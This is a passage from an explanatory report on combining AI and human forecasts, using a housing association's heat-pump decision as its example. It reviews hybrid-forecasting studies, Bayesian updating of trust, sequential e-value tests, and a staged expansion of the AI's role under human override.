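The association gave the AI and its engineers equal weight without any 12-year results to guide it. Experiments show how people and AI have done together on questions that resolve sooner, but they can't supply those 12-year results. Researchers use "hybrid" for three arrangements: a person forecasts with advice from an AI, an AI forecasts after seeing what people think, or each forecasts separately and someone combines the numbers. Success with one arrangement is weak evidence that the others work. A person with an AI adviser can beat an unaided person and still do worse than the AI alone, so it also matters which of the two a hybrid is compared with.

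### A human crowd with statistical models

The largest early trial took place before modern chatbots. In 2019 IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, ran a contest for systems that combined human and machine forecasts. *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes one entrant, SAGE. Over eight months, 1,085 people forecast 398 questions on subjects such as oil prices, disease outbreaks and international conflict. About half the people, the control group, had no machine help. The rest used SAGE, which showed some of them charts of past data and others both the charts and forecasts from simple statistical models. SAGE then pooled the forecasts of people and models. On questions with a clear data series, it gave a model's forecast as much weight as the forecasts of eight average people.

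SAGE's best method had a Brier score of 0.3065, about 10% better than the control group's best score of 0.3398, on a version of the score that runs from 0 to 2. Very little of that improvement came from adding the models' forecasts to the pool. When Benjamin and colleagues recalculated the scores one change at a time, a better way of weighting people's forecasts produced 31% of the gain. Adding SAGE's users to the control group's forecasters brought the total to 97%, and adding the models' forecasts produced the last 3%. The models may also have helped indirectly, because some SAGE users had seen their forecasts. But adding those users also roughly doubled the size of the crowd, which could have improved the score even if the models had influenced no one.

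Access to the models did not help the average user, who scored slightly worse than the average person in the control group, but more skilled users benefited. The models alone beat the average person but fell a little short of the best combination of human forecasts, partly because the models made a few very bad predictions.

### Seeing the other side's forecast

By late 2023, language models could make forecasts themselves. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) asked 12 models 31 yes-or-no questions from a three-month Metaculus tournament. The models' median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.20, compared with 0.19 for the median forecasts of the tournament's 925 human forecasters. The difference was not statistically significant, though 31 questions were only enough to rule out gaps larger than about 0.08.

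In a second experiment, GPT-4 and Claude 2 made forecasts, then revised them after receiving the median human forecast. The revisions improved their accuracy by 17% to 28%, but a simple average of each model's first forecast and the human median was more accurate than the revised forecast.

| Model | First forecast | After seeing the human median | Simple average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
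| Claude 2 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Both models adjusted their forecasts in the right direction, but calculating an average was more accurate than letting the models set the size of the adjustment. The differences in the last two columns are small, and the significance tests counted three runs of each question as separate results, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

*When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026), a much larger recent study, also favours keeping the forecasts separate. It combined language models' forecasts with those of markets, human crowds and statistical methods. When the models saw the outside forecast before making their own, the improvement available from combining the two fell by about half, from 0.0015 to 0.0007 in Brier score, because a model that has seen the outside forecast tends to repeat part of it.

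People can also take advice from an AI. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned each of 991 people one of three chatbots and asked them to forecast six quantities about five weeks ahead, such as the number of commercial flights in operation on 31 December 2023. The table shows their average errors, scaled so that different questions could count equally.

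| Chatbot | Average error | Leaving out one unusual question |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, told not to forecast | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, told to act as a superforecaster | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, told to be overconfident and neglect base rates | 0.64 | 0.47 |

The two stronger chatbots cut their users' forecasting errors by 24% and 28%, and the one designed to give bad advice helped about as much as the one designed to give good advice. This similarity depended on one question about the computing power of the Bitcoin network. Without that question, users of the good adviser were significantly more accurate than users of the bad one, who still beat the control group.

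When the researchers asked the bad adviser directly how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe by sea in December, its answer was nearly six times too high, yet its users did about as well on that question as the control group, so they weren't simply copying its answers. Xu and colleagues point out that the trial doesn't isolate why the advice helped. One possibility is that most people have no idea how many aircraft are in the air or how fast the Bitcoin network computes, so even a poor adviser can stop them from being wrong by a factor of a thousand. Engineers forecasting a heat pump's failure rate would gain less from that kind of help.

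The trial found no consistent evidence that AI advice worsened people's combined forecast by making their individual forecasts too similar. It compared AI advice with a weaker chatbot, not with the stronger AI working alone, so it can't show whether the people added anything.

### Pooling with market prices

The clearest recent gains come from combining AI forecasts with market prices. The report *AIA Forecaster* tested an AI system from the investment firm Bridgewater on 322 actively traded markets in politics, economics and technology, at five dates each. The AI scored 0.126 and the market 0.111, where lower is better. A combination that gave the AI about a third of the weight scored 0.106, about 4% better than the market.

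The AI was clearly the weaker forecaster here, but it made different errors. In a separate test on live markets, its forecasts typically differed from the market price by about 23 percentage points. On ForecastBench's easier market questions, the AI was the stronger forecaster, and adding the market price made its score slightly worse.

Tiwari and colleagues found a similar benefit from even weaker models. They tested four open models, without web search, on 4,974 resolved questions. The best model had a Brier score 25% worse than the outside forecasts, but combining all four with those forecasts improved the score by 3.35% (95% range 1.8% to 4.9%). The events had already happened, so some outcomes may have leaked into the models' training data. On 1,173 later questions the gain was about as large, but its 95% range included zero.

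The benefit was smallest where many people had already contributed. The best mixture gave the models about 20% of the weight in the quarter of market and crowd questions with the fewest participants, and 3% in the quarter with the most. On Polymarket, a large prediction market where traders bet real money, the improvement was too small to distinguish from zero. An association with three engineers is more like the questions with few participants, so it might gain more from an AI's forecast than a large market would.

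*Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes markets in which people and AI trading programs bet together on whether published research findings would hold up in a repeat study. Mixed markets did at least as well overall as markets with only people or only programs, though the experiments covered few studies and results varied by field.

The human forecast here is a market price, which reflects the views of many people with money at stake, some of whom may be using AI themselves. These results therefore don't show that adding one person's opinion would help.

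### When people made the result worse

In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, the human partners were much less accurate than the best AI model. People and AI models read the same summaries of 30 technology projects on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site, while the projects were still raising money. They compared the projects in pairs and predicted which would raise more. The best model's ranking correlated at 0.74 with the final results. The best of three trained investors reached 0.45, and the combined ranking of 346 managers reached 0.19.

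Combining the best model's forecasts with the best investor's lowered the model's correlation to 0.67. Pools of the top three models, of all the models, and of every person and model also did worse than the best model alone. The only pool that did better combined the best model with another strong model and reached 0.77, which was not a significant improvement. The paper uses the term "augmentation trap" for the danger that a human reviewer will mostly add errors when a machine is already much more accurate.

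However, nobody knew beforehand which model would win. When the researchers repeated the test with 26 new projects, the correlation between the models' rankings in the two rounds was only about 0.54. A buyer who picked the first round's winner could not have relied on it to win again, and pooling forecasts protects against choosing the wrong model.

The managers were also more useful than their low correlation suggests. The five projects they ranked highest raised 85% as much as the true top five, compared with 50% for the best investor's picks. They made most of their mistakes among the mediocre projects, where an investor has little to lose. Several AI models did about as well on this measure.

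Results can also depend on how people use the AI. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a pilot in which 77 people in teams of three each gave individual forecasts on Polymarket questions, with or without a language model. Ming afterwards sorted the AI users into three groups by how they had used the model.

| Forecaster | People | Brier score |
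|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| People who used the AI to check a guess they already had | 9 | 0.317 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| AI alone, average of four models | – | 0.055 |
| Market price | – | 0.035 |

The nine people who reasoned back and forth with the AI beat every model in the study. Ming writes that they matched or exceeded the market, but their average was slightly worse than the market's. The nine who used the AI to check a guess did worse than they would have by answering 50% to every question. The average across all 42 AI users works out to 0.136, slightly better than people without AI and far worse than the AI alone.

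People in the most successful group scored higher on curiosity, intellectual humility and the ability to see other points of view. General reasoning ability predicted accuracy among people working alone but not among AI users. Ming did not assign people to a way of working, so the traits, the method or something else could explain the group's success. The group's nine people could also have come from as few as three teams. The pilot justifies further study of how people use AI advice, but it is too small to base a hiring policy on.

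It does suggest a precaution. If the engineers' answers to short-range questions don't get more accurate after they read the AI's reasons, the association should stop letting them revise their forecasts.

### Discussion or a vote

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports experiments on group judgement with 507 people. Participants chose between a true and a false claim about an unfamiliar technology. They answered once, read a debate in which two copies of an AI model defended opposite claims, and answered again. Some then discussed the question with other people, and some with two AI models instructed to take opposite sides.

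In the mixed groups, people's accuracy rose from 50.5% before the debate to 54.3% after it and 57.1% after the discussion. Neither increase was significant. In the all-human groups, it rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after the debate, then fell to 62.2% after the discussion. When Carro and colleagues combined people's separate answers by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When they gave more weight to more confident people's votes, it rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it.

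Voting produced the largest gains, partly because those groups started lower. Voters and people who talked ended with nearly the same accuracy, so the extra time spent on discussion brought no detectable benefit. This was a hard test of a mixed group because one of the two AI participants always had to argue for the false claim. The association's AI would instead give its best estimate, on a question with no settled answer.

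AI-only panels of seven gained from discussion when their members were drawn from different models, but not when they were all copies of one model. In the panels of copies, outvoted members gave in more often when they were right than when they were wrong. So if the association lets several copies of its AI discuss the pump, their eventual agreement will be poor evidence that they are right.

### What decides whether pooling helps

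Tiwari and colleagues state the condition that explains most of these results. A second forecaster helps if, when it disagrees with the first, its forecast tends to differ in the direction of the truth, even if it is no more accurate than the first.

Suppose the engineers give ten pump models a 60% chance each of lasting, and six of them last. The engineers' Brier score is 0.24. The AI gives 95% to five models, four of which last, and 5% to the other five, two of which last. It is badly overconfident and scores 0.27. But the average of the two forecasts scores 0.20, better than either, because the AI usually disagreed with the engineers in the right direction. If three models in each group of five had lasted instead, the AI's disagreements would have contained no information, and the average would have scored 0.29, worse than the engineers' forecast alone.

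In the Kickstarter tournament, the human investors were the weaker forecasters. They read the same summaries as the models, so they had little information that the models lacked. When they disagreed with the best model, they were usually wrong. The liquid-market test had the opposite result because the AI had apparently found or weighed some evidence differently from the traders.

As AI gets better, adding human forecasts can go from improving the combined forecast to making it worse, even if people's own accuracy doesn't change. Suppose human and AI errors have a correlation of 0.5. By the formulas in "Weighting AI and human forecasts when the AI has no track record", an equal average becomes worse than the AI alone once people's typical error is about 30% larger than the AI's. Giving the human forecasts less weight can still improve on the AI alone until people's typical error is twice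 the AI's, at which point the best weight for them is zero. If the correlation is 0.75, people reach these two thresholds when their typical error is 14% and 33% larger than the AI's.

Equal weighting therefore fails well before human forecasts stop being useful. If an association starts at 50:50 and never revisits the weights, its combined forecasts could become less accurate than a good AI's alone, even though a smaller human share would still have improved on the AI.

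### Do people still add accuracy?

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts, argues in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* for combining superforecasters with AI instead of choosing between them. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, a co-author of the 12-model study, expressed a similar view in Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online journal. He also noted that the study's human crowd was made up of educated adults, not elite forecasters, so matching them did not mean matching the best human forecasters. *Hybrid Intelligence Forecasting*, a review of the field, holds that human judgement remains critical where data are sparse or the situation is complex.

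The opposing view is that this was true only while AI was weaker. The Kickstarter study found no gain from adding people, and most AI users in Ming's pilot did worse than the AI alone. In July, Astral Codex Ten reported that a few top superforecasters were no longer confident they could beat AI. If the best human forecasters are only level with AI, most organisations' own staff are probably behind it on questions that anyone can research online.

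Both sides can cite real results because they are considering different people. The evidence against keeping people in the pool comes mainly from students, managers and investors with no special knowledge of the questions, while the evidence for it comes largely from markets and crowds. None of these experiments pooled a leading 2026 system with a team of superforecasters, the combination Good Judgment recommends. None tested specialists with private records and years of hands-on experience, the group the association's engineers most resemble.

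People can also be useful without improving the probability. Good Judgment notes that someone must decide which questions to ask, and that leading models still struggle to write clear, resolvable questions on complex topics. An engineer who notices that "failure" should include a compressor that runs but no longer heats the house makes the forecast more useful, even if the AI then estimates the probability better than the engineer does. This is a good reason to involve engineers, but it doesn't justify giving their probabilities half the weight.

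For the association, the dispute therefore depends on whether its engineers have knowledge that the AI lacks. The association can check this by comparing scores for the AI's forecasts, the engineers' forecasts and the average of the two on its 300 short-range questions.

### Beyond a few months

That check would still be a short-run test, like nearly all the experiments. SAGE's questions stayed open for 87 days on average and eight months at most. The 12-model study used a three-month tournament, the wait for outcomes in the chatbot trial was about five weeks, and the liquid markets all resolved within one spring. None of these studies measured whether a hybrid was more accurate than its members over a decade.

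Hybrids might do better at long horizons if people and AI make more varied mistakes about a distant future, or worse if both rely on the same few long-range studies. Without long-horizon results, the main reason to pool the pump forecasts is to hedge.

A forecast that differs from the true chance worsens the expected Brier score by the square of the difference. Suppose the true chance that few pumps fail is either the AI's 80% or the engineers' 60%. Adopting the wrong figure worsens the expected score by 0.04, and adopting the right one leaves it unchanged. Hedging with the average of 70% worsens it by 0.01 in either case. Adopting the AI's forecast alone therefore gives a better expected score than the equal average only if the association is more than 75% sure that the AI's figure is the right one.

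## Updating trust by Bayes' rule as outcomes arrive

The association started with equal weights for the AI and the engineers, and it needs a rule for changing them as forecasts resolve. It can use Bayes' rule if it expresses its trust as the probability that a specific claim about the AI is true. Suppose the AI is either "good", meaning its 80% forecasts come true 80% of the time, or "bad", meaning they come true only 50% of the time. Before seeing any results, a sceptical association might put the chance that the AI is good at 20%.

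People update this kind of belief poorly in their heads. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used a simulated AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After learning whether each answer was correct, they moved their estimates of the AI's accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule implies. They also carried impressions from one task to the next, although the AI's accuracy differed between tasks. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), a reanalysis of the data by the same researchers, found that 67% of the estimates didn't move at all after feedback, though some people may have been rounding. Writing down the Bayes' rule calculation makes it harder to ignore a result.

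### From log scores to a Bayes factor

1. Convert the starting probability, called the prior, to odds: 20% / 80% = 0.25.
2. For each resolved forecast, divide the probability of that outcome if the AI is good by its probability if the AI is bad. This gives 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 when the event happens and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 when it doesn't.
3. Multiply these ratios together. The product is the Bayes factor.
4. Multiply the prior odds by the Bayes factor, and convert the resulting odds back to a probability by dividing them by one plus themselves.

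If 16 of 20 forecasts come true, the Bayes factor is 1.6¹⁶ × 0.4⁴, or about 47. The odds become 0.25 × 47 = 11.8, and trust rises from 20% to 92%.

| Forecasts that came true, out of 20 | Bayes factor | Trust, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.18 | 4% |
| 13 | 0.74 | 16% |
| 14 | 3.0 | 42% |
| 15 | 12 | 75% |
| 16 | 47 | 92% |
| 17 | 189 | 98% |

Each success in place of a failure multiplies the Bayes factor by four, so two lucky results can raise trust from 42% to 92%. A bad AI would get 14 or more right about 6% of the time, and a good one would get 13 or fewer right about 9% of the time.

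An association that already keeps log scores can get the same answer by subtraction. When an event happens, a forecast of 80% scores ln 0.8 − ln 0.5 = 0.470 more than a forecast of 50%. When it doesn't, the 80% forecast scores 0.916 less. Over the 20 forecasts, the difference is 16 × 0.470 − 4 × 0.916 = 3.855, which gives a Bayes factor of e^3.855, or about 47. The logarithm of the Bayes factor is always the difference between the two log scores, as Dawid and Musio (2014) explain in *Bayesian Model Selection Based on Proper Scoring Rules*. A difference in Brier scores can't be converted to a Bayes factor this way.

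### Results that move together

The calculation assumes that the 20 outcomes are independent, which they wouldn't be if they all concerned pumps in the same winter. With a correlation of 0.2 between outcomes, the formula from the audit gives 20/(1 + 19 × 0.2), so the 20 results count as about 4 independent ones.

A simple correction is to shrink the difference in log scores in the same proportion. The difference falls from 3.855 to 0.80, the Bayes factor falls from 47 to 2.2, and trust rises only to 36%. A fuller calculation, in which a shared influence can push all 20 outcomes the same way, gives about 30%. The correction also reduces the loss of trust after poor results, so with 12 successes trust falls to 15% instead of 4%.

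Asking more questions about the same winter hardly helps. A thousand of them would count as about five independent questions, and if 80% of the forecasts came true, trust would reach only 40%. Spreading the questions across unrelated groups helps much more. If the original 20 came from four such groups of five, they would count as 11 independent questions, and the same 16 successes would raise trust to 68%.

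### Choosing the rival claim

Bayes' rule can only divide trust among the hypotheses it is given. In the association's audit, 72 of the AI's 100 forecasts of 80% came true. If the only hypotheses are "good" and "bad", the Bayes factor is about 3,600 and trust in "good" rises above 99%, even though the audit suggested that the AI is overconfident.

The association can fix this by adding a third claim, that the AI is mildly overconfident and its 80% forecasts come true 70% of the time. The audit results are 5.7 times as likely under this claim as under "good". If the association starts with 20% on "good" and 40% on each of the other two claims, it ends with 8% on "good", 92% on "mildly overconfident" and almost nothing on "bad". It should write down all the claims before it sees the results.

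The engineers' own forecasts can also serve as the rival, and the Bayes factor then shows how far to shift weight between them and the AI. Suppose that on 20 short-range questions the AI assigns each event a probability of 80%, the engineers assign 60%, and 15 of the events happen. The odds in the AI's favour are multiplied by 0.8/0.6 for each event that happens and by 0.2/0.4 for each that doesn't. This gives a Bayes factor of 2.3 in the AI's favour, so equal weights become 70% for the AI and 30% for the engineers on questions of this kind.

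With enough results, this method gives nearly all the weight to either the AI or the engineers, even when a mixture would forecast better. The association should therefore include the average of their forecasts as another candidate. Here a constant 70% forecast has a Bayes factor of 2.4 against the engineers, slightly better than the AI's.

One confident mistake can outweigh many good forecasts, because the log score depends on the ratio between probabilities, as *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) points out. If the AI gives 99% to something that doesn't happen and the engineers give it 60%, that question divides the AI's odds by 40. The association should check that such a question resolved correctly before acting on the result.

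### The ceiling on long-range trust

So far, "good" describes forecasts that resolve within months. To judge the 12-year forecast, the association must also estimate how likely a predictor that is good at short range is to be good at long range. Suppose that chance is 50%, and that a predictor that is bad at short range has a 10% chance of being good at long range. ("What short-run accuracy says about long-run accuracy" covers the evidence on transfer.) Then:

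long-range trust = short-range trust × 50% + (1 − short-range trust) × 10%

With short-range trust at 92%, long-range trust is 0.92 × 50% + 0.08 × 10%, or about 47%. If the 20 results have a correlation of 0.2, short-range trust is 36% and long-range trust is 24%. Even if the association became certain that the AI was good at short range, its long-range trust would be 50%.

Suppose the association would use the AI's 80% forecast if the AI were good at long range, and the engineers' 60% otherwise. At 47% trust, its combined forecast is 0.47 × 80% + 0.53 × 60% = 69.4%, just below the 70% break-even point. At the 50% ceiling, the forecast is exactly 70%. On these assumptions, no amount of success on short-range questions can justify buying the new pump for all 4,000 homes.

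To raise the ceiling, the association needs evidence about long-range accuracy, and forecasts at intermediate horizons can provide some. Suppose a predictor that is good at six months has an 80% chance of being good at three years. Suppose also that the chance of being good at 12 years is 60% for a predictor that is good at three years and 5% for one that is bad at three years. The ceiling from six-month results alone is then 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 5% = 49%. Once three-year results show that the AI is good at that horizon, the ceiling rises to 60%.

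The records of other predictors can help too. A simple formula for updating a rate is:

new estimate = (S × old estimate + successes) / (S + new cases)

S is the number of past cases the old estimate counts as. Biswas and colleagues use the same formula as their benchmark for rational updating. Suppose the association counts its 50% transfer estimate as four cases, then finds records of ten predictors that were good at short range, eight of which were also good at long range. The estimate becomes (4 × 0.5 + 8)/(4 + 10), or 71%. Short-range trust of 92% would then give long-range trust of 67%. Ten such records are hard to find, especially for AI systems.

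Endurance tests could raise trust above the ceiling more directly. Suppose the AI gives ten pump models an 80% chance each of passing a test that simulates 12 years of use, and eight pass. The Bayes factor is 1.6⁸ × 0.4², or 6.9. Because these results bear on long-range accuracy, the association can apply the factor after the transfer step. Trust then rises from 47% to 86%. If the association thinks a laboratory result provides only half as much evidence as 12 years in a real home, it can halve the logarithm of the factor, and trust rises to 70% instead.

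### Choosing the prior

The best starting point for a prior is how often similar systems have turned out to be good. If other landlords have tested ten AI systems on their own maintenance questions and two were good, a prior of 20% is reasonable. The association should leave any evidence it used to choose the prior out of the Bayes factor, to avoid counting it twice.

A predictor's past record deserves a lot of weight if the predictor hasn't changed. In the geopolitical tournament that Karvetski and colleagues studied, a person's accuracy in one season had an average correlation of 0.70 with their accuracy in the next. But the correlation between a person's past accuracy and the accuracy of any one forecast was only 0.13, so even a good record is weak evidence about the accuracy of a single forecast, such as the pump forecast.

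A win in a forecasting competition justifies less confidence than it seems to. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) describes a contest of 100 questions, each with a true probability of 50%. A contestant who answers 40% or 60% at random has about a 15% chance of beating a perfect forecaster, who answers 50% every time. If 20 vendors guessed like this, there would be a 96% chance that at least one beat the perfect forecaster. Longer contests reduce the problem. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) reports that over 400 questions, a forecaster whose probabilities are 10 points off has a 2% chance of beating a perfect one.

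Asking several chatbots how reliable the AI is would add little to asking one. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) asked language models for starting estimates to use in statistical analyses. Estimates from two vendors' models correlated at 0.985 on one dataset and 0.991 on another, about as closely as repeated answers from one model.

The table shows how much the prior matters after 16 of 20 forecasts come true.

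| Prior | Short-range trust, independent results | Short-range trust, correlation of 0.2 | Long-range trust, independent results | Long-range trust, correlation of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 71% | 11% | 39% | 14% |
| 20% | 92% | 36% | 47% | 24% |
| 50% | 98% | 69% | 49% | 38% |

If the results are independent, people with very different priors end up fairly close together on how much to trust long-range predictions. Correlated results provide too little evidence to settle their disagreement, so the association then needs to justify its prior more carefully.

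### Sharing evidence between subjects and horizons

The AI may have a long record on boilers but only a few results on heat pumps. If the association ignores the boilers, it has too little evidence, but if it combines everything, a good record on boilers could hide a poor one on heat pumps. A hierarchical model pulls the estimate for each subject towards the average for related subjects, most strongly where there are few results. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which applies such models to tests of language models, says that this gives more stable estimates than either treating groups separately or combining them, particularly when some groups have far fewer results than others.

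Suppose the AI has made eight 80% forecasts about heat pumps and four came true. Its 80% forecasts about boilers, ventilation and solar panels came true 75% of the time. If we give that average the weight of 12 forecasts, the estimated chance that an 80% heat pump forecast comes true is (12 × 0.75 + 4)/(12 + 8), or 65%. If 40 of 80 heat pump forecasts had come true, the estimate would be 53%, because the heat pump results would count for much more than the average.

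The association can use the data to help decide how many cases the average is worth. If the AI does about equally well on boilers, ventilation and solar panels, it probably does about as well on heat pumps, and the average might be worth 100 cases. The estimate for heat pumps would then be 73%. If its success rate varies widely between the three, the average might be worth only two cases, and the estimate would be 55%. Three subjects are too few to measure this variation well, so the association should try several values for the number of cases.

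It also has to decide which subjects are related. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) shares evidence between programming in Python and in C++, but not between programming and law. The paper also weights subjects by how often users will ask about them, so compressors would count most in this association's overall estimate.

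*CUBICS* (2026), a method for estimating the performance of machine-learning components in safety-relevant systems, uses fractional updates when it is unclear whether a result is relevant at all. If there is a 40% chance that another landlord's homes have water as hard as the association's, a successful forecast about those homes could count as 0.4 of a result, multiplying the odds by 1.6^0.4, or 1.21, instead of 1.6.

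The same kind of model can share evidence between horizons, so that results at six months, one year and two years each help estimate accuracy at the others. But it has no outcomes at 12 years, so its estimate for that horizon depends on an assumption about how quickly accuracy declines as the horizon lengthens, which is the transfer problem again.

### Discounting old results

When the vendor replaces the model, the old results describe a different predictor, though the new model may share much of the old one's training and software. The association could discard the old results and return to its 20% prior, or it could give them partial weight by multiplying the old difference in log scores by a number between 0 and 1. With a multiplier of 0.5, the Bayes factor falls from 47 to 6.9 and trust falls from 92% to 63%.

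To choose the multiplier, the association can ask both versions the same open questions before the old one becomes unavailable. It can keep most of the old evidence if their forecasts differ no more than one version's repeated answers do, but should keep little if they often disagree. The old record still applies in full to the old version's forecasts, including the 80% pump forecast if that version made it. The association should also ask the new version the pump question and judge its answer separately.

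Old results can become less informative even if the model stays the same, because the questions change. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) tested 19 open models on 12 sets of dated tasks, such as classifying patents and answering medical questions, and used earlier scores to predict later ones. Using only the latest year's score reduced the prediction error by about a third compared with averaging all past years. With monthly scores, using only the latest month reduced it by about a fifth, and methods that also gave older months some weight did better still. The results support gradually reducing the weight of old evidence instead of discarding it all at once, although these were not forecasting tasks.

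Fading old results limits how much evidence can accumulate. If the association gets 20 independent results a year and halves the weight of old ones every year, its evidence can never exceed the equivalent of 40 results (20 + 10 + 5 + ...). The record responds to change, but it can't provide the near-certainty that a longer record could.

### Looking at the results every month

The association will want to check the scores as they arrive, but repeated checks make ordinary significance tests unreliable. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the association checks once, at a time it chose in advance. If it checks ten times at even intervals and stops at the first significant result, the chance is about 19%.

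An e-value is a measure of evidence that stays valid however often you check it. Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026), in *E-values as statistical evidence*, explain it as the winnings from a bet. Suppose a bettor stakes £1 against the claim that the AI's 80% forecasts have only a 50% chance of coming true. The bettor's money is multiplied by 1.6 whenever one of these forecasts comes true and by 0.4 whenever one fails. If the claim is right, the average factor is 0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1, so the bettor can't expect to make a profit, whatever rule they use to decide when to stop, and the chance that their money ever reaches £20 is at most 1 in 20.

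After 16 successes in 20, the bettor has £47. The association can reject, at the 5% level, the claim that the AI is bad, however many times it checked the results along the way. This takes no extra work because the winnings equal the Bayes factor. They are equal because "bad" means a success rate of exactly 50%. Chugg and colleagues warn that a Bayes factor is not generally an e-value when the claim under test covers a range of possibilities.

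To decide when to withdraw its trust, the association can run the opposite bet, against the claim that the AI is good. The bettor's money is multiplied by 2.5 after each failure and by 0.625 after each success. After 12 successes in 20, the bettor has only £5.40, but after 11 they would have £22. The 4% trust after 12 successes is therefore largely due to the association's initial scepticism. With a prior of 50%, trust would be 16%.

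Comparing two forecasters this way takes more care, because both may be at least slightly wrong. Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, developed tests of whether one forecaster is better on average. An earlier method tested the claim that one forecaster is at least as good as the other on every question. Rejecting that claim shows only that the other forecaster was better at some point, which is rarely surprising. For example, the engineers might be better in cold winters even if the AI is better overall.

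Choe and Ramdas applied their method to 25,165 baseball games, comparing forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight with Las Vegas betting odds. The betting odds were better on average, but the range for the difference did not consistently exclude zero until after about 10,000 games, far more than the number of questions the association could ask about compressors.

Forecasts with longer horizons also overlap. Two 12-month forecasts made a month apart share 11 months of events, so a bettor can't simply multiply the winnings from both. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (Grob, Daniele and Ziegel, 2026) splits monthly forecasts into 12 streams, averages the highest winnings each stream has reached, and multiplies the threshold by e × ln 12, or about 6.8. A £20 threshold becomes £135, so the test takes longer to detect a bad forecaster.

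Continuous checking can still reveal failures that a single test at the end would miss. In one example from Grob and colleagues, a model forecast euro-area inflation one month ahead. An ordinary test over the whole period detected no miscalibration (p = 0.815). But the winnings from betting against the model, after staying near their starting value for years, climbed from late 2022 to on the order of ten million because the model had underestimated how uncertain inflation had become. An AI with a good record in ordinary winters could likewise underestimate the uncertainty in an extreme one.

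### Are these numbers falsely precise?

A critic could object that the association has guessed its prior, the correlation between outcomes, and the chance of transfer, and that the formula only makes these guesses look scientific. This is true of any single figure. Someone who sees "47%" in a report may take it for a measurement, so the association shouldn't publish a figure without its assumptions.

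But an engineer who says, without giving numbers, that the AI "has earned some trust" is also guessing how far short-range success carries over to long-range predictions, and nobody can check the guess. With numbers, colleagues can see which assumption they disagree about and whether the disagreement matters.

The association can also use ranges instead of single guesses. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues start with a set of plausible priors and report the resulting range of answers. The table shows how the answer for 16 successes in 20 varies when one assumption at a time changes from a starting point of a 20% prior, independent results and a 50% chance of transfer.

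| Assumption | Range tried | Long-range trust |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 5% to 50% | 39% to 49% |
| Correlation between outcomes | 0.2 to 0 | 24% to 47% |
| Chance that a predictor good at short range is good at long range | 30% to 70% | 28% to 65% |

The chance of transfer matters most, so the association would learn more from a few long-range results than from arguing about the prior. Long-range trust is 12% if the association combines the least favourable assumptions and 69% if it combines the most favourable. The combined pump forecast then ranges from 62% to 74%, which includes the break-even point. The AI's record therefore doesn't settle the purchase, but the association can use the range to set limits on the AI's role, as "Widening the AI's role in stages" explains.

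## Widening the AI's role in stages

Trust of 47% is too low for the AI to decide which pump goes into 4,000 homes, but it can justify a smaller role. The association can widen that role in four stages.

| Stage | Evidence needed to enter | Limit on exposure | What to record | What sends the AI back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shadow run | A written plan for questions and scoring | No decision depends on the AI | Each forecast, its date, model version, inputs and result | A new model version restarts the run |
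| 2. Advice beside a human forecast | Better live scores than the base rate, with no unexplained faults in the data | Engineers answer first and make the decision | Both forecasts, their average, and any decision the advice changed | The average scores worse than the engineers alone |
| 3. Small or reversible decisions | The average beats the engineers on similar questions | A cap on total expected loss | What the association did, what it would otherwise have done, costs and early wear | Wear, failures or scores pass a preset level |
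| 4. Default use with human override | Many resolved outcomes on the same subject, at the same horizon and with similar stakes | Only that kind of decision, with a cap on any single one | Every override, the reason for it and how it turned out | Overrides regularly beat the AI, or the permission expires |

The 300-question audit was a shadow run, because the association scored the AI's forecasts without acting on them. At the third stage, a forecast can change what the association does, but only where a mistake would do little harm or the association can undo it, such as when it orders spare compressors that the supplier will take back. At the fourth stage, the AI's forecast stands unless someone overrides it. The record of overrides shows whether staff are catching the AI's mistakes or adding their own.

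Each stage applies to one kind of forecast, not to the whole system. The AI might reach the fourth stage for winter spare parts forecasts within a few years, but its 12-year forecasts can't reach that stage before the first of them resolves in 2038.

### Changing one thing at a time

The association can widen the AI's role by subject (from boilers to heat pumps), by horizon (from six months to three years) or by stakes (from a £5,000 order to a £500,000 one). If it changes all three at once and the forecasts go wrong, it won't know which change was responsible. And if each change independently has an 80% chance of working, the chance that all three work is only 51%.

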